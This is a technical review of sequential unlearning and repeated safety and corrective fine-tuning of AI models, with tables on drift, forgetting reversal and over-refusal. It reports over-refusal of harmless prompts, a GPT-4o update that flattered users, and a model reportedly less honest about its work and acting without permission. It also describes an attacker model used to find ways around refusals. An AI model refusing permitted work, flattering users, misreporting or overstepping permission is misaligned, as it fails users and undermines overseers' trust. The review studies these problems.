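Chourasia and Shah drop the convexity requirement. They add noise to every step of gradient descent, both in training and after each deletion, and report a deletion guarantee for losses that are smooth and bounded. A language model's usual loss isn't bounded, because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct next word approaches zero. Their guarantee also compares the patched model with any random model that doesn't depend on the deleted record, not necessarily with a clean retrain. It therefore limits what someone can learn about the record from the patched model, but not how far that model has drifted.

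Later research on certification for neural networks includes *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025). Shang and colleagues describe that work as complementary to their own sequential guarantees and list non-convex models as an open direction.

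## Sequential unlearning in large networks without a proven bound

Certified unlearning relies on a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. Developers can still delete data from these networks with methods that have no proven bound, but they then need experiments to find out how far the model drifts. In these experiments, sequences of deletions fail in three ways: the damage from each pass adds up; earlier passes partly erase the targets of later ones, which then remove too much; and deleted material comes back.

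### Three unlearning methods and how they overshoot

Let π be the probability that the model gives a particular answer from the forget set. Ordinary training raises log π. Gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

L = log π

averaged over the forget set. The name refers to climbing the usual loss, −log π, instead of descending it. Since log π goes to minus infinity as π approaches zero, L has no minimum.

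Gradient ascent steps also grow as the model forgets. If the model chooses between two answers and gives the forgotten one probability π, each step changes that answer's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), in proportion to 1 − π. Ordinary training follows the same rule, so it slows down as π approaches 1, while gradient ascent speeds up because it pushes π toward 0. For logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples, Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient never falls below a fixed positive value, so the weights keep moving as long as training continues.

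Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It minimises

L = (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), with r = π/π_ref

Here π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference model gives the same answer, and β is a positive constant. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). If the reference is the model before unlearning, this factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the model forgets. The table shows how strong each method's steps are for an answer with a starting probability of 0.9, with β = 1.

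| Probability of the answer | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The brake depends on the reference model. If a developer replaces the reference model with the latest model before each request, r resets to 1 each time. For an answer that earlier passes have already pushed down to 0.1, the first step then has a strength of 0.90 instead of 0.18.

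Task-vector subtraction takes a detour. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, so that it knows this data even better, and then moves the original weights θ the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_ft − θ)

The difference θ_ft − θ is the task vector, and λ sets how much of it to subtract. The fine-tuning loss can't fall below zero, so fine-tuning converges, as Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove for logistic regression. Their proof doesn't cover the subtraction, which can still lower the answer's probability too far. Suppose fine-tuning always raises that probability to 0.99, and λ = 1. If the probability starts at 0.9, fine-tuning raises the log-odds by 2.4, and subtracting 2.4 from their original value gives a probability of 0.45. If earlier passes have already lowered the probability to 0.1, fine-tuning raises the log-odds by 6.8, and the subtraction gives a probability of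 about 0.0001.

None of these methods is designed to match the retrained model's behaviour. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, found that a retrained model gives deleted answers a wide range of probabilities, since the remaining data make some of them easy to guess. Pushing all of them towards zero therefore makes some less likely than they would be in a retrained model.

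Their experiments use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A language model learns about these authors only through fine-tuning, so researchers can produce a retrained model by repeating the fine-tuning without the deleted authors. Lu and colleagues deleted 400 questions from a Llama 2 model in a single pass and measured what share of each correct answer's words the model still produced in the right order:

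| Model | Deleted questions | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Both methods had already overshot after the first request. To limit such damage, developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set or penalize changes to the model's predictions on it.

### Damage that adds up and damage that compounds

Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish between accumulative decline, in which every pass reduces general ability somewhat and the losses add up, and cascading degradation, in which earlier passes make later ones more harmful. They found cascading degradation when they removed five groups of TOFU authors in sequence. Every round reduced general ability more than the same deletion made from the original model, and the excess grew with each round, even though they had tuned the runs to reach similar levels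 of forgetting. A joint patch for all the groups up to that round caused only a mild decline.

In a separate test on a small model, Phi-1.5, Wuerkaixi and colleagues combined NPO with training on the retain set. Unlearning the first group lowered general ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.524 to 0.482, and unlearning the fifth and last group lowered it from 0.309 to 0.184. The last drop was about three times as large as the first, even though they halved the learning rate after every round.

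General damage could also explain why later requests do more harm, since a model that has already lost ability may be easier to harm further. An experiment with mixed topics suggests that overlap between requests matters too. When a model unlearned a Harry Potter book after a set of BBC news articles, its general ability fell less than when it unlearned two Harry Potter books in a row. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove, for gradient ascent on a logistic model, that unlearning one dataset makes the weights move further during a later pass on a related one. This happens because, as the table of step strengths shows, an answer whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 before its turn gets an initial push nine times as strong.

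### Forgotten material that returns

Park and colleagues use the term "knowledge erosion" when accuracy on retained data declines over several passes, and "forgetting reversal" when the model again recognises data it had forgotten. Their main experiment removes three classes at a time from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The figures below are percentages, averaged over three runs that each removed different classes.

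| Method | Retained classes, phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Previously forgotten classes, phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 76.6 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD | 68.5 | 53.8 | 37.9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Boundary Shrink | 63.2 | 61.4 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 36.7 |
| NegGrad | 64.3 | 68.1 | 64.7 | 68.8 | 65.4 |
| SalUn | 72.0 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 16.1 | 16.8 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 76.7 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 0 | 0 |
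| SCRUB | 77.2 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| SAFER | 75.7 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 0 | 0 |

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) had the worst knowledge erosion, though its runs varied widely. NegGrad, gradient ascent applied to a classifier, had the worst forgetting reversal. After phase 1, the NegGrad model recognised 16% of the images it was supposed to forget. After phase 2, in which it had to forget three other classes, it recognised 69% of those images.

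A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so an image stays forgotten only while at least one other class outscores its true class. Each new unlearning pass changes the scores of all classes. If an earlier pass left the true class only slightly behind, a small change is enough to bring it back, and the developer no longer has the old forget set to check for this.

SCRUB and SAFER, Park and colleagues' own method, drifted little in this test. Both stayed within about one percentage point of the retrained model on retained classes and recognised at most 2% of images from previously forgotten ones. In phase 3, however, SCRUB still recognised 7.6% of images from the classes that phase was meant to remove. SCRUB trains the model to match the original on retained data and differ from it on the forget set. SAFER keeps the network's internal representations of each retained class tightly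 clustered and pushes the score of a forgotten class below the scores of retained ones.

SSD, Boundary Shrink and NegGrad had the lowest final accuracy on retained classes, and they are also the three methods that don't train on retained images. Training on retained data can repair damage from earlier unlearning steps, but it isn't always enough. Phi-1.5 lost most of its general ability under NPO even though that run included such training.

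Zero recognition is sometimes the wrong target, as shown by a second experiment in which the classifier guesses the age group of a face and each phase removes all photographs of 20 people. A retrained model has never seen these people but can still estimate their ages, so it correctly classified 62% of the previously forgotten photographs in phase 2 and 67% in phase 3.

SalUn's accuracy on the same forgotten photographs rose from 28% to 52%. This counts as forgetting reversal, but it brought SalUn closer to the retrained model because earlier passes had lowered its accuracy too far. By phase 3, SCRUB correctly classified every photograph it was supposed to have just forgotten, compared with 72% for the retrained model. SAFER also drifted, scoring 12 points above the retrained model on previously forgotten photographs. A method that stays close to the retrained model when whole classes are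 removed may therefore fail when the people whose data is deleted share labels with everyone else.

### Sequences of requests to language models

Gradient ascent fails early in language models. Xu and colleagues sent 100 deletion requests to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and accuracy on both forgotten and retained data had dropped sharply after the first 25 requests. Removing data in a single pass had little effect on accuracy on retained data.

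They then extended the test to 300 requests and compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on the retained data. Their retention score is

1 − |R/R* − 1|

where R is the average performance of the patched model on retained data and R* is that of the comparison model. A score of 1 means the two match, and the lowest possible score is zero.

| Method, Llama 3 8B | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests |
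|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| NPO with a penalty on retained data | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

ALKN is Wuerkaixi and colleagues' version of task-vector subtraction. It is designed to change different weights for each request, and it uses weaker training targets for data that the model has already partly forgotten. FIT, by Xu and colleagues, skips text that closely repeats an earlier request. It uses a gentler method when a request strongly influences the model, and it updates only the quarter of the layers most relevant to the request.

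Drift doesn't always increase steadily. Gradient ascent with retain training almost destroyed the Llama model, which then partly recovered, presumably because the retain training repaired some of the damage. On Qwen3-14B, the same method's score fell from 0.85 after 60 requests to 0.44 after 300.

General tests can miss much of the difference between two models. After 300 requests, the FIT model scored 65.6% on MMLU and the comparison model scored 66.0%, but the FIT model's retention score was 0.71, meaning that their performance on the retained data differed by 29%.

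Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to stop new deletions from disturbing old ones. Their method, COP, resembles AlphaEdit's protection of old keys, but protects the model's responses to forgotten data instead of retained data. After each request, it records the main directions of the forget set's inputs to each layer, as the columns of a matrix V. If G is the gradient for the next request, COP uses

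G(I − VVᵀ)

For any input x made up of the recorded directions, VVᵀx = x, so the update doesn't change the layer's output. If this holds for every input at every layer, later deletions can't change the model's response to the forgotten example. The protection is approximate in practice because COP keeps only the strongest directions and the optimiser changes the update after the projection.

Belieni and colleagues tested COP on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights and five requests, each covering two TOFU authors. General ability started at 0.599:

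| Method | After one request | After five requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.159 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.526 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.496 |
| NPO with COP | 0.575 | 0.532 |

COP can't affect the first request, because there is nothing to protect yet, so any difference at that point must have another source, such as the separate tuning of each version. Gradient ascent gives the clearest comparison, since its two versions start with almost no difference between them. The experiment shows that COP preserves general ability, but it used one random seed and no retrained model, so it doesn't show that COP reduces the distance to a clean retrain.

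COP also preserves any drift that earlier requests have caused in the protected directions, which corresponds to ρ = 1. Retain training can't repair that drift, because the projection applies to it as well. Each request uses up directions that later requests might need. At the limit of 256 directions per request, a layer with 2,048 inputs, the standard width in this model, could run out after eight requests.

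ALKN collapsed in the same experiment, from 0.534 after one request to 0.004 after five. In Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own test, also on five groups of TOFU authors, it only fell from 0.513 to 0.453, and in Xu and colleagues' test it still worked after 300 requests. The models, settings and data differ, so a method's stability in one test is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

Lu and colleagues compared a sequence of deletions directly with retraining. Their method, DareU, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some answers and penalises others. A small classifier estimates whose data each answer came from, and the model loses reward when the classifier attributes an answer to a deleted author. Unlike gradient ascent, DareU doesn't give nonsense the highest reward. Over five rounds of 80 questions, DareU stayed close to the retrained model on deleted questions.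 Its score on retained questions was what Lu and colleagues call decent, but probably still below the retrained model's, since a single pass over all 400 questions had already left the model at 0.80, compared with 0.92 after retraining.

### Image generators and distance from the original weights

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) made a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion forget 12 artistic styles, or 12 kinds of object, one after another. A separate classifier checked whether the generated images still showed a given style or object. With two existing unlearning methods, the model continued to suppress the forgotten concepts but soon lost many others, and after 12 requests it no longer produced meaningful images.

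Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the distance between the patched weights and the original ones. This distance grew sharply when they removed concepts sequentially, but stayed nearly constant when they removed them jointly, whether they removed one concept or many. More training steps don't explain the difference. In one comparison, both methods used about 2,100 steps to remove six concepts, and the sequential model still moved much further.

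They support this explanation with a bound. If d is the distance from the original weights, the loss on retained concepts changes by at most

g·d + ½·h·d²

where g is the size of that loss's gradient at the original weights and h is the size of its curvature. The bound limits the damage at small distances, but doesn't show that a large distance causes damage. Better evidence comes from three remedies that reduced the distance, since all three also preserved more of the retained concepts.

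The direction of the movement also matters. After the model unlearned the style "Abstractionism", it lost the most accuracy on styles whose names were closest in meaning, as measured by the model's own text representation. Lee and colleagues therefore removed from each update the directions that related concepts use. This best preserved other styles when the model was forgetting styles, and other objects when it was forgetting objects.

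Drift is different from distance from the original model. To measure it, Lee and colleagues would have had to retrain a model from scratch, which they say would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.

In another experiment, they mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For many concepts, the images barely changed until the mixture reached a threshold, and then the concept vanished. A deletion just past its threshold could presumably be reversed just as suddenly if a later patch moved the weights slightly back toward their original values.

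### What the remedies limit and what they require

The remedies limit different parts of an update, and most require the developer to store something between requests.

| Remedy | What it limits | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | Size of each update | Latest weights |
| Selective fine-tuning | Number of weights that change | Latest weights |
| ALKN | Overlap between requests, strength of each pass | Retain set, record of changed weights |
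| FIT | Repeated text, number of layers, strength of each pass | Retained data, numerical summaries of earlier requests |
| COP | Changes in directions that earlier forget sets use | Retain set, recorded directions for each layer |
| Projection for related concepts | Changes in directions that related concepts use | List of related concepts |
| Model merging | Starting point of each deletion | Original weights, one set of changes per request |
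| SAFER | Spread within retained classes, scores of forgotten classes | Retain set |
| DareU | Answers that point to deleted data | Retain set, classifier trained on all the data |

The norm penalty that Lee and colleagues tested limits the size of each update but not the total change, because it measures distance from the latest model rather than the original. Twelve equal updates in the same direction would still move the model twelve times as far as one. In the drift recursion, such a penalty reduces the new error δ but doesn't remove inherited error.

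Model merging avoids carrying error from one deletion to the next by unlearning each concept separately from the original weights. It then keeps the largest changes from each result and averages them. Of the three general remedies that Lee and colleagues compared (norm penalties, selective fine-tuning and merging), merging preserved the most overall. However, averaging weakens each deletion, possibly below the threshold at which its concept disappears.

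Storage can also conflict with the purpose of deletion. The original weights needed for merging still contain everything that users asked to remove. COP's recorded directions and FIT's summaries also come from deleted data, so Chourasia and Shah's objection to hidden states applies to them. SAFER avoids this problem by starting each pass from the latest weights with only the retain set, but this gives the developer no direct way to check that earlier deletions still hold.

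Most of these experiments are short. Park et al. ran three phases, Belieni et al. and Lu et al. ran five, and Lee et al. ran twelve. Wuerkaixi et al. mostly ran three to five, with one sequence of seven. Xu et al. note that earlier tests on language models typically used fewer than ten requests.

FIT's own results show that a short test can be very misleading. Without its rule for choosing a gentler or stronger method, the retention score after 60 requests was 0.82, close to the full method's 0.88. After 300 requests, the score was 0.07, compared with 0.71 for the full method, and accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems was 14% instead of 57%.

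## Repeated corrective fine-tuning

A deletion request specifies the data to remove, whereas in corrective fine-tuning the developer has only some examples of better answers and relies on training to extend the improvement to similar requests. That training also changes answers that needed no correction, and the next fine-tune starts from the changed model.

### Why a correction spreads

To make a corrective fine-tune, a developer collects prompts that the model handles badly, pairs each with a good answer, and minimises

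L(θ) = −log π(answer | prompt)

averaged over these pairs, starting from the latest weights. With reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers instead and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Either way, the loss contains nothing about any other prompt unless the developer adds more data.

How much corrective fine-tuning changes a model's answers to other prompts depends on which internal features those prompts share with the training prompts. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score s starts at −2, rises by w₁ if the request contains a dangerous-sounding word, and rises by w₂ if it has a harmful purpose. Both weights start at zero. Every request in the corrective data has both features, so training raises w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. By the time the model refuses 95% of these requests, it also refuses most harmless questions that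 contain such a word, such as how to kill a frozen program.

| Request | Refused before (%) | After training on harmful requests (%) | With harmless questions added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous word, harmful purpose | 12 | 95 | 95 |
| Dangerous word, harmless purpose | 12 | 62 | 12 |
| Neither | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Training on the harmful requests alone can't separate the two features. If the developer adds harmless questions with the same words, w₁ goes back to zero and the output depends only on w₂.

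Similarly, in a real network, a small training step on one prompt changes another prompt's score roughly in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. In the example, this product is 2 for two harmful requests and 1 for a harmful and a harmless one, so training on a harmful request raises the harmless request's score half as much as it raises the other harmful request's score.

*Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured what safety fine-tuning erases. Zhao and colleagues trained language models on a mixture of useful tasks and toxic, biased or harmful text, and then on safe examples only. Safe behaviour returned quickly, but the models also lost some of the useful material. The largest model (7 billion weights) forgot the unsafe text much faster than the tasks, while the smallest (334 million) forgot both at the same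 rate. Even the largest model stopped forgetting selectively when the safe examples covered a different kind of harm from the unsafe ones. When safe and unsafe training alternated, the models immediately recalled the "forgotten" unsafe material, so the safety rounds had apparently suppressed it without removing it.

### One fix through three later rounds

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tracked one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, through three later fine-tunes of two public chat models, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion). These fine-tunes taught the ordinary skills of completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each.

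In some runs they added 500 safety examples to every round, 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking ones with helpful answers. They used these examples in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model to give the stored answers. Distillation trains it to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible next word. The loss is

L = task loss + β·(loss on stored answers) + α·(squared distance from the original model's scores)

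with α and β each set to 0 or 1. The table shows percentages after the third round, averaged over three task orders. The harmful requests come from a test called HarmBench. The harmless ones are the 250 prompts in another test, XSTest, that look unsafe but are safe to answer.

| Training in each round | Llama 3, harmful answered | Llama 3, harmless refused | Mistral, harmful answered | Mistral, harmless refused |
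|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 4.8 |
| Task only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 69.6 | 2.8 |
| Task and distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 46.7 | 7.9 |
| Task and supervised replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 1.0 | 28.0 |
| Task and both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 17.3 |

Llama 3 lost much of the fix after training on the tasks alone, although none of the task data was harmful. Distillation kept the fix almost unchanged. Supervised replay strengthened the fix, but the model then refused a quarter of the harmless questions.

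Task training weakened refusals in general. On a harder set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the original Llama 3 refused 72.4%, and the model trained only on tasks refused 11.1%. Judged by that test alone, the three rounds of training improved the model by reducing its excessive refusals.

Distillation works well for Llama 3 because the original model already refused most harmful requests. The original Mistral model answered half of them, and distillation preserved this behaviour. Penalising departures from a model's original behaviour therefore reduces drift only where that behaviour already matches a clean retrain's.

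Supervised replay over-generalised much as the simple refusal model above did, even though 30% of its examples were harmless. On OR-Bench, Mistral's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. In two task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also combined replay and distillation with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Mistral's refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts was then 11 to 15 percentage points lower, but it answered 1 to 6 points more of the harmful HarmBench requests. They measured refusals of harmless prompts only before the first round and after the last, so the increase could have been gradual or happened entirely in the first round.

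Test scores on the three skills did not show whether a model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. An internal measure did not show it either. Other researchers have found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests and largely controls refusal. In Mistral, this direction turned by about the same angle under task training as under supervised replay, but the model answered 70% of the harmful requests after task training and 1% after supervised replay.

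The damage didn't build up regularly either. Training on science questions raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers by 5 points when it came first, and by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where it came last. These larger increases look like the cascading degradation that Wuerkaixi and colleagues found in unlearning. Code training had the opposite pattern, raising the rate by 25 points when it came first and lowering it by 2 to 14 points when it came last. Three rounds are too few to estimate ρ.

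Other work supports distillation, though mostly over a single round. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares continual-learning methods, which train a network on one task after another, and reports that Dark Experience Replay, the distillation method in the table, best balances safety and usefulness. *SafeAnchor* (2026) notes that earlier defences all address adaptation to a single task and do not address cumulative erosion.

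A developer can sometimes make a model handle unsafe requests more safely without making it refuse more harmless ones. OpenAI reports this improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But Astra is a new model generation, so the result is only weak evidence that a patch could do the same.

### Consecutive safety rounds

Few experiments make every round of training a safety fix. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In each round, an attacking model searched for new ways around the defending model's refusals. The researchers stored the successful attacks, paired them with refusals, and trained the defender on these pairs together with 20,000 ordinary conversations.

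| Measure (%) | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of six known attacks, average | 15.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Success of the strongest of the six | 68.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School arithmetic | 75.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Following instructions | 60.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 28.7 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
| Average of eleven general tests | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 |

The fixes from round 1 still worked after round 2. Average ability stayed level because gains in other areas offset losses of 7 points in arithmetic and 6 in following instructions.

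The first round helped far more than the second against newly invented attacks. The attacker succeeded on 73 of 100 test goals against the original defender and on 4 after round 1. When it searched again, it succeeded on 9, and round 2 reduced that to 7.

Wang, Qin and colleagues trained the defender from the original weights in both rounds to reduce forgetting, so their results don't show that safety patches work well when applied on top of one another. Their published algorithm never empties the store of attacks, so the second defender is close to a single patch trained on both rounds' attacks together. The strongest known attack succeeded against the original model 68.5% of the time, and the second defender started from those same weights, so it must have relearned the first fix from the stored data. Most of the loss in arithmetic came in round 1 and hardly grew afterwards, as expected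 when each round starts from the original weights.

Wang, Qin and colleagues don't report how often their models refuse harmless requests. They included XSTest in the training data to prevent such refusals, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. They also didn't train a second defender from the first one's weights, which would have shown how much forgetting the restart avoids.

None of these experiments compares a series of corrective fine-tunes with a joint fine-tune or a clean retrain. Dong and colleagues' test of ten consecutive safety edits also lacks that comparison, so the drift of a model after many safety patches is still unmeasured.

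### Cases from deployed models

Developers have described a few regressions in their own models. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes an early one. Meta improved these models in several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on answers sampled from the one before. The models improved overall, but the third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

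The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates since the model's launch a year earlier, each with new training after pretraining. OpenAI often tests many small changes separately before combining them into one update.

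The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

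This is a fault in how changes combine within one update, so a joint patch could have had it too. OpenAI also describes this training as starting from a pretrained base model. If every update started there, the five updates weren't applied on top of one another.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later case that comes closer to accumulation, in which a verbal habit grew over several model generations. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and grew again with GPT-5.4. The habit arose because the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of the word. During training, the habit also grew in responses without the personality, by nearly the same proportion.

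The habit then passed from one model to the next through the data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning examples, and it found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Retraining from scratch on the unfiltered examples would probably have reproduced the habit, so a retrain removes this kind of error only if the developer also cleans the data.

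In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the model was less lazy but had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. The report gives no cause, so it doesn't establish that a fix for laziness led to the other changes.

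Cases like these prove that a new round of training can damage something an earlier round got right, but not that the damage accumulates. To test for accumulation, a developer would have to apply the same update to the original model and to the repeatedly patched one, and check whether the patched one gets worse by more. No developer has published such a test for these models. The cases also don't show how common such regressions are, because several things changed at once in most of them and companies choose which failures to describe.

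### Replay and quadratic penalties

Meta's repair is a form of replay, which mixes examples from earlier rounds into the current one. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, connect methods of this kind to the recursive estimators of signal processing. Their simplest case is a linear model that makes a small correction after each example and stores nothing but its weights. If one set of weights θ* fits all the examples, and each input x has length 1, the error in the weights changes as follows:

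new θ − θ* = (I − γxxᵀ)(θ − θ*)

where γ is the step size. The correction removes error only in the direction of the current input. If the inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, the expected squared error shrinks with each example by a factor of at most

1 − γ(2 − γ)λ

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ. With γ = 1 and inputs spread evenly over 100 directions, λ is 0.01 and each example removes 1% of the squared error that is left. If a direction never appears in the later data, λ is zero and an error in that direction stays for good. Replay keeps λ above zero for the directions that earlier fixes depend on, so it can bring ρ below 1 for them.

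A developer who can't keep old data can keep a summary of it. Write L_old for the loss on all earlier data and L_new for the loss on the latest. The joint patch minimises L_old + L_new. Near the old optimum θ_old, the old loss is roughly a parabola:

L_old(θ) ≈ constant + ½(θ − θ_old)ᵀH(θ − θ_old)

H is again the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model with squared loss this is exact, and H is the inverse covariance that a Kalman filter would carry. For a large network H is far too big to store. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps only an estimate of its diagonal and minimises

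L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_old,ᵢ)²

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to weight i, and it measures how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. The online Laplace method adds the new values of F to a running total after every round and centres the penalty on the latest weights, so its storage doesn't grow.

Keeping only the diagonal discards the interactions between weights. Suppose an old fix requires two weights a and b to add up to 2, with loss ½(a + b − 2)², and the model has a = b = 1. A new fix requires a = 3, with loss ½(a − 3)². Both fixes hold when a = 3 and b = −1.

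| Method | a | b | Error on the old fix | Error on the new fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fix only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty with diagonal of H | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty with full H | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay of the old example | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal penalty increases with any change in a but does not push b to change. The problem gets worse in the next round, when the online method centres its penalty on a = 2 and b = 1 and so preserves the incorrect sum of 3. This is the case ρ = 1, in which the penalty does not pull the sum back to 2. Replay can repair damage from earlier rounds because the replayed example still has a loss whenever the sum is wrong.

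Another problem, also found in filters, is that the running total grows with every round, so the weights become harder to change and later fixes have less effect. Some versions shrink the old total by a constant forgetting factor each round, so the oldest fixes lose their protection first.

Replay has limits too. A small store of past examples covers only some of the directions that matter, and Peng and Vidal note that a network can still forget temporarily when it starts training on a new task. For unlearning, replay can't include the deleted data.

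### Why sequential Bayesian updating still fails

Penalties with a diagonal H are crude, so a better approximation might solve the problem. Bayes' rule says what the ideal summary is. If p(θ | D₁) is the probability of each setting of the weights given the first dataset, then

log p(θ | D₁, D₂) = log p(D₂ | θ) + log p(θ | D₁) + constant

The posterior (the updated distribution over the weights) after one round serves as the prior for the next. If every update is exact, the final posterior is the same as from training on all the data at once, regardless of the order of the rounds. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) tested how close a real network can come to this.

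They used a tiny network with ten hidden units and five simple tasks, each of which was to separate circles from squares in a different part of a plane. They drew samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of using a single parabola. This method is slow but comes as close to the true posterior as current techniques allow. They then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

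The network still forgot the earlier tasks, and did hardly better than with a much cruder approximation. The same network classified every test example correctly when trained on all five tasks together, so it had enough capacity. Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the fitted mixture. Many settings of the weights solve the first task, but only some also suit the second. The mixture gives almost no probability to some settings that suit later tasks, and the next update can't recover them.

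Networks drawn from the mixture performed as well on the current task as the original samples did. A developer who tests each patch only when it is new could miss this kind of error, because it does harm only in later rounds.

Exact updating can also fail if the model is too simple. Kessler and colleagues estimate one number from readings that scatter around −1 for the first 110 steps and around +1 for the next 110. Exact Bayesian updating ends near 0, which is wrong for both halves. With 200 readings in the first half and 20 in the second, the estimate would end at about −0.82 because the larger dataset would dominate. A single fit to all the readings would give the same answer. Two corrective fine-tunes can conflict similarly when one teaches a model to refuse some kind of question and the other teaches it to answer. Retraining on all the data together won't resolve the conflict, so the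 developer has to supply information that distinguishes the two cases.

Kessler and colleagues conclude that it's better to model how the data arise than to pass on a distribution over weights. Their method stores a typical internal representation for each class of image and is competitive with the best Bayesian methods on standard tests. The method suits classifiers, but it isn't obvious what would replace a class in a chat model.

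### Continued training and a fresh start

Even if a developer replays all the old data in every round, the model may not match a clean retrain. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained some image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and trained others on the whole dataset from random weights. Both groups fitted the training images about equally well, but those that had started on half the data were less accurate on new images. None of the data was wrong or missing in the second stage, so the starting point alone made the difference.

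One remedy is to shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little random noise before each new stage. This closed most of the gap with a model trained from scratch and took less training. Unlike a covariance reset, shrinking the weights discards part of the estimate itself.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) reports that networks trained on thousands of image tasks in a row gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Resetting a small share of rarely used units at regular intervals prevented this. Drift could therefore come from a declining ability to learn new corrections, as well as from damage to earlier ones.

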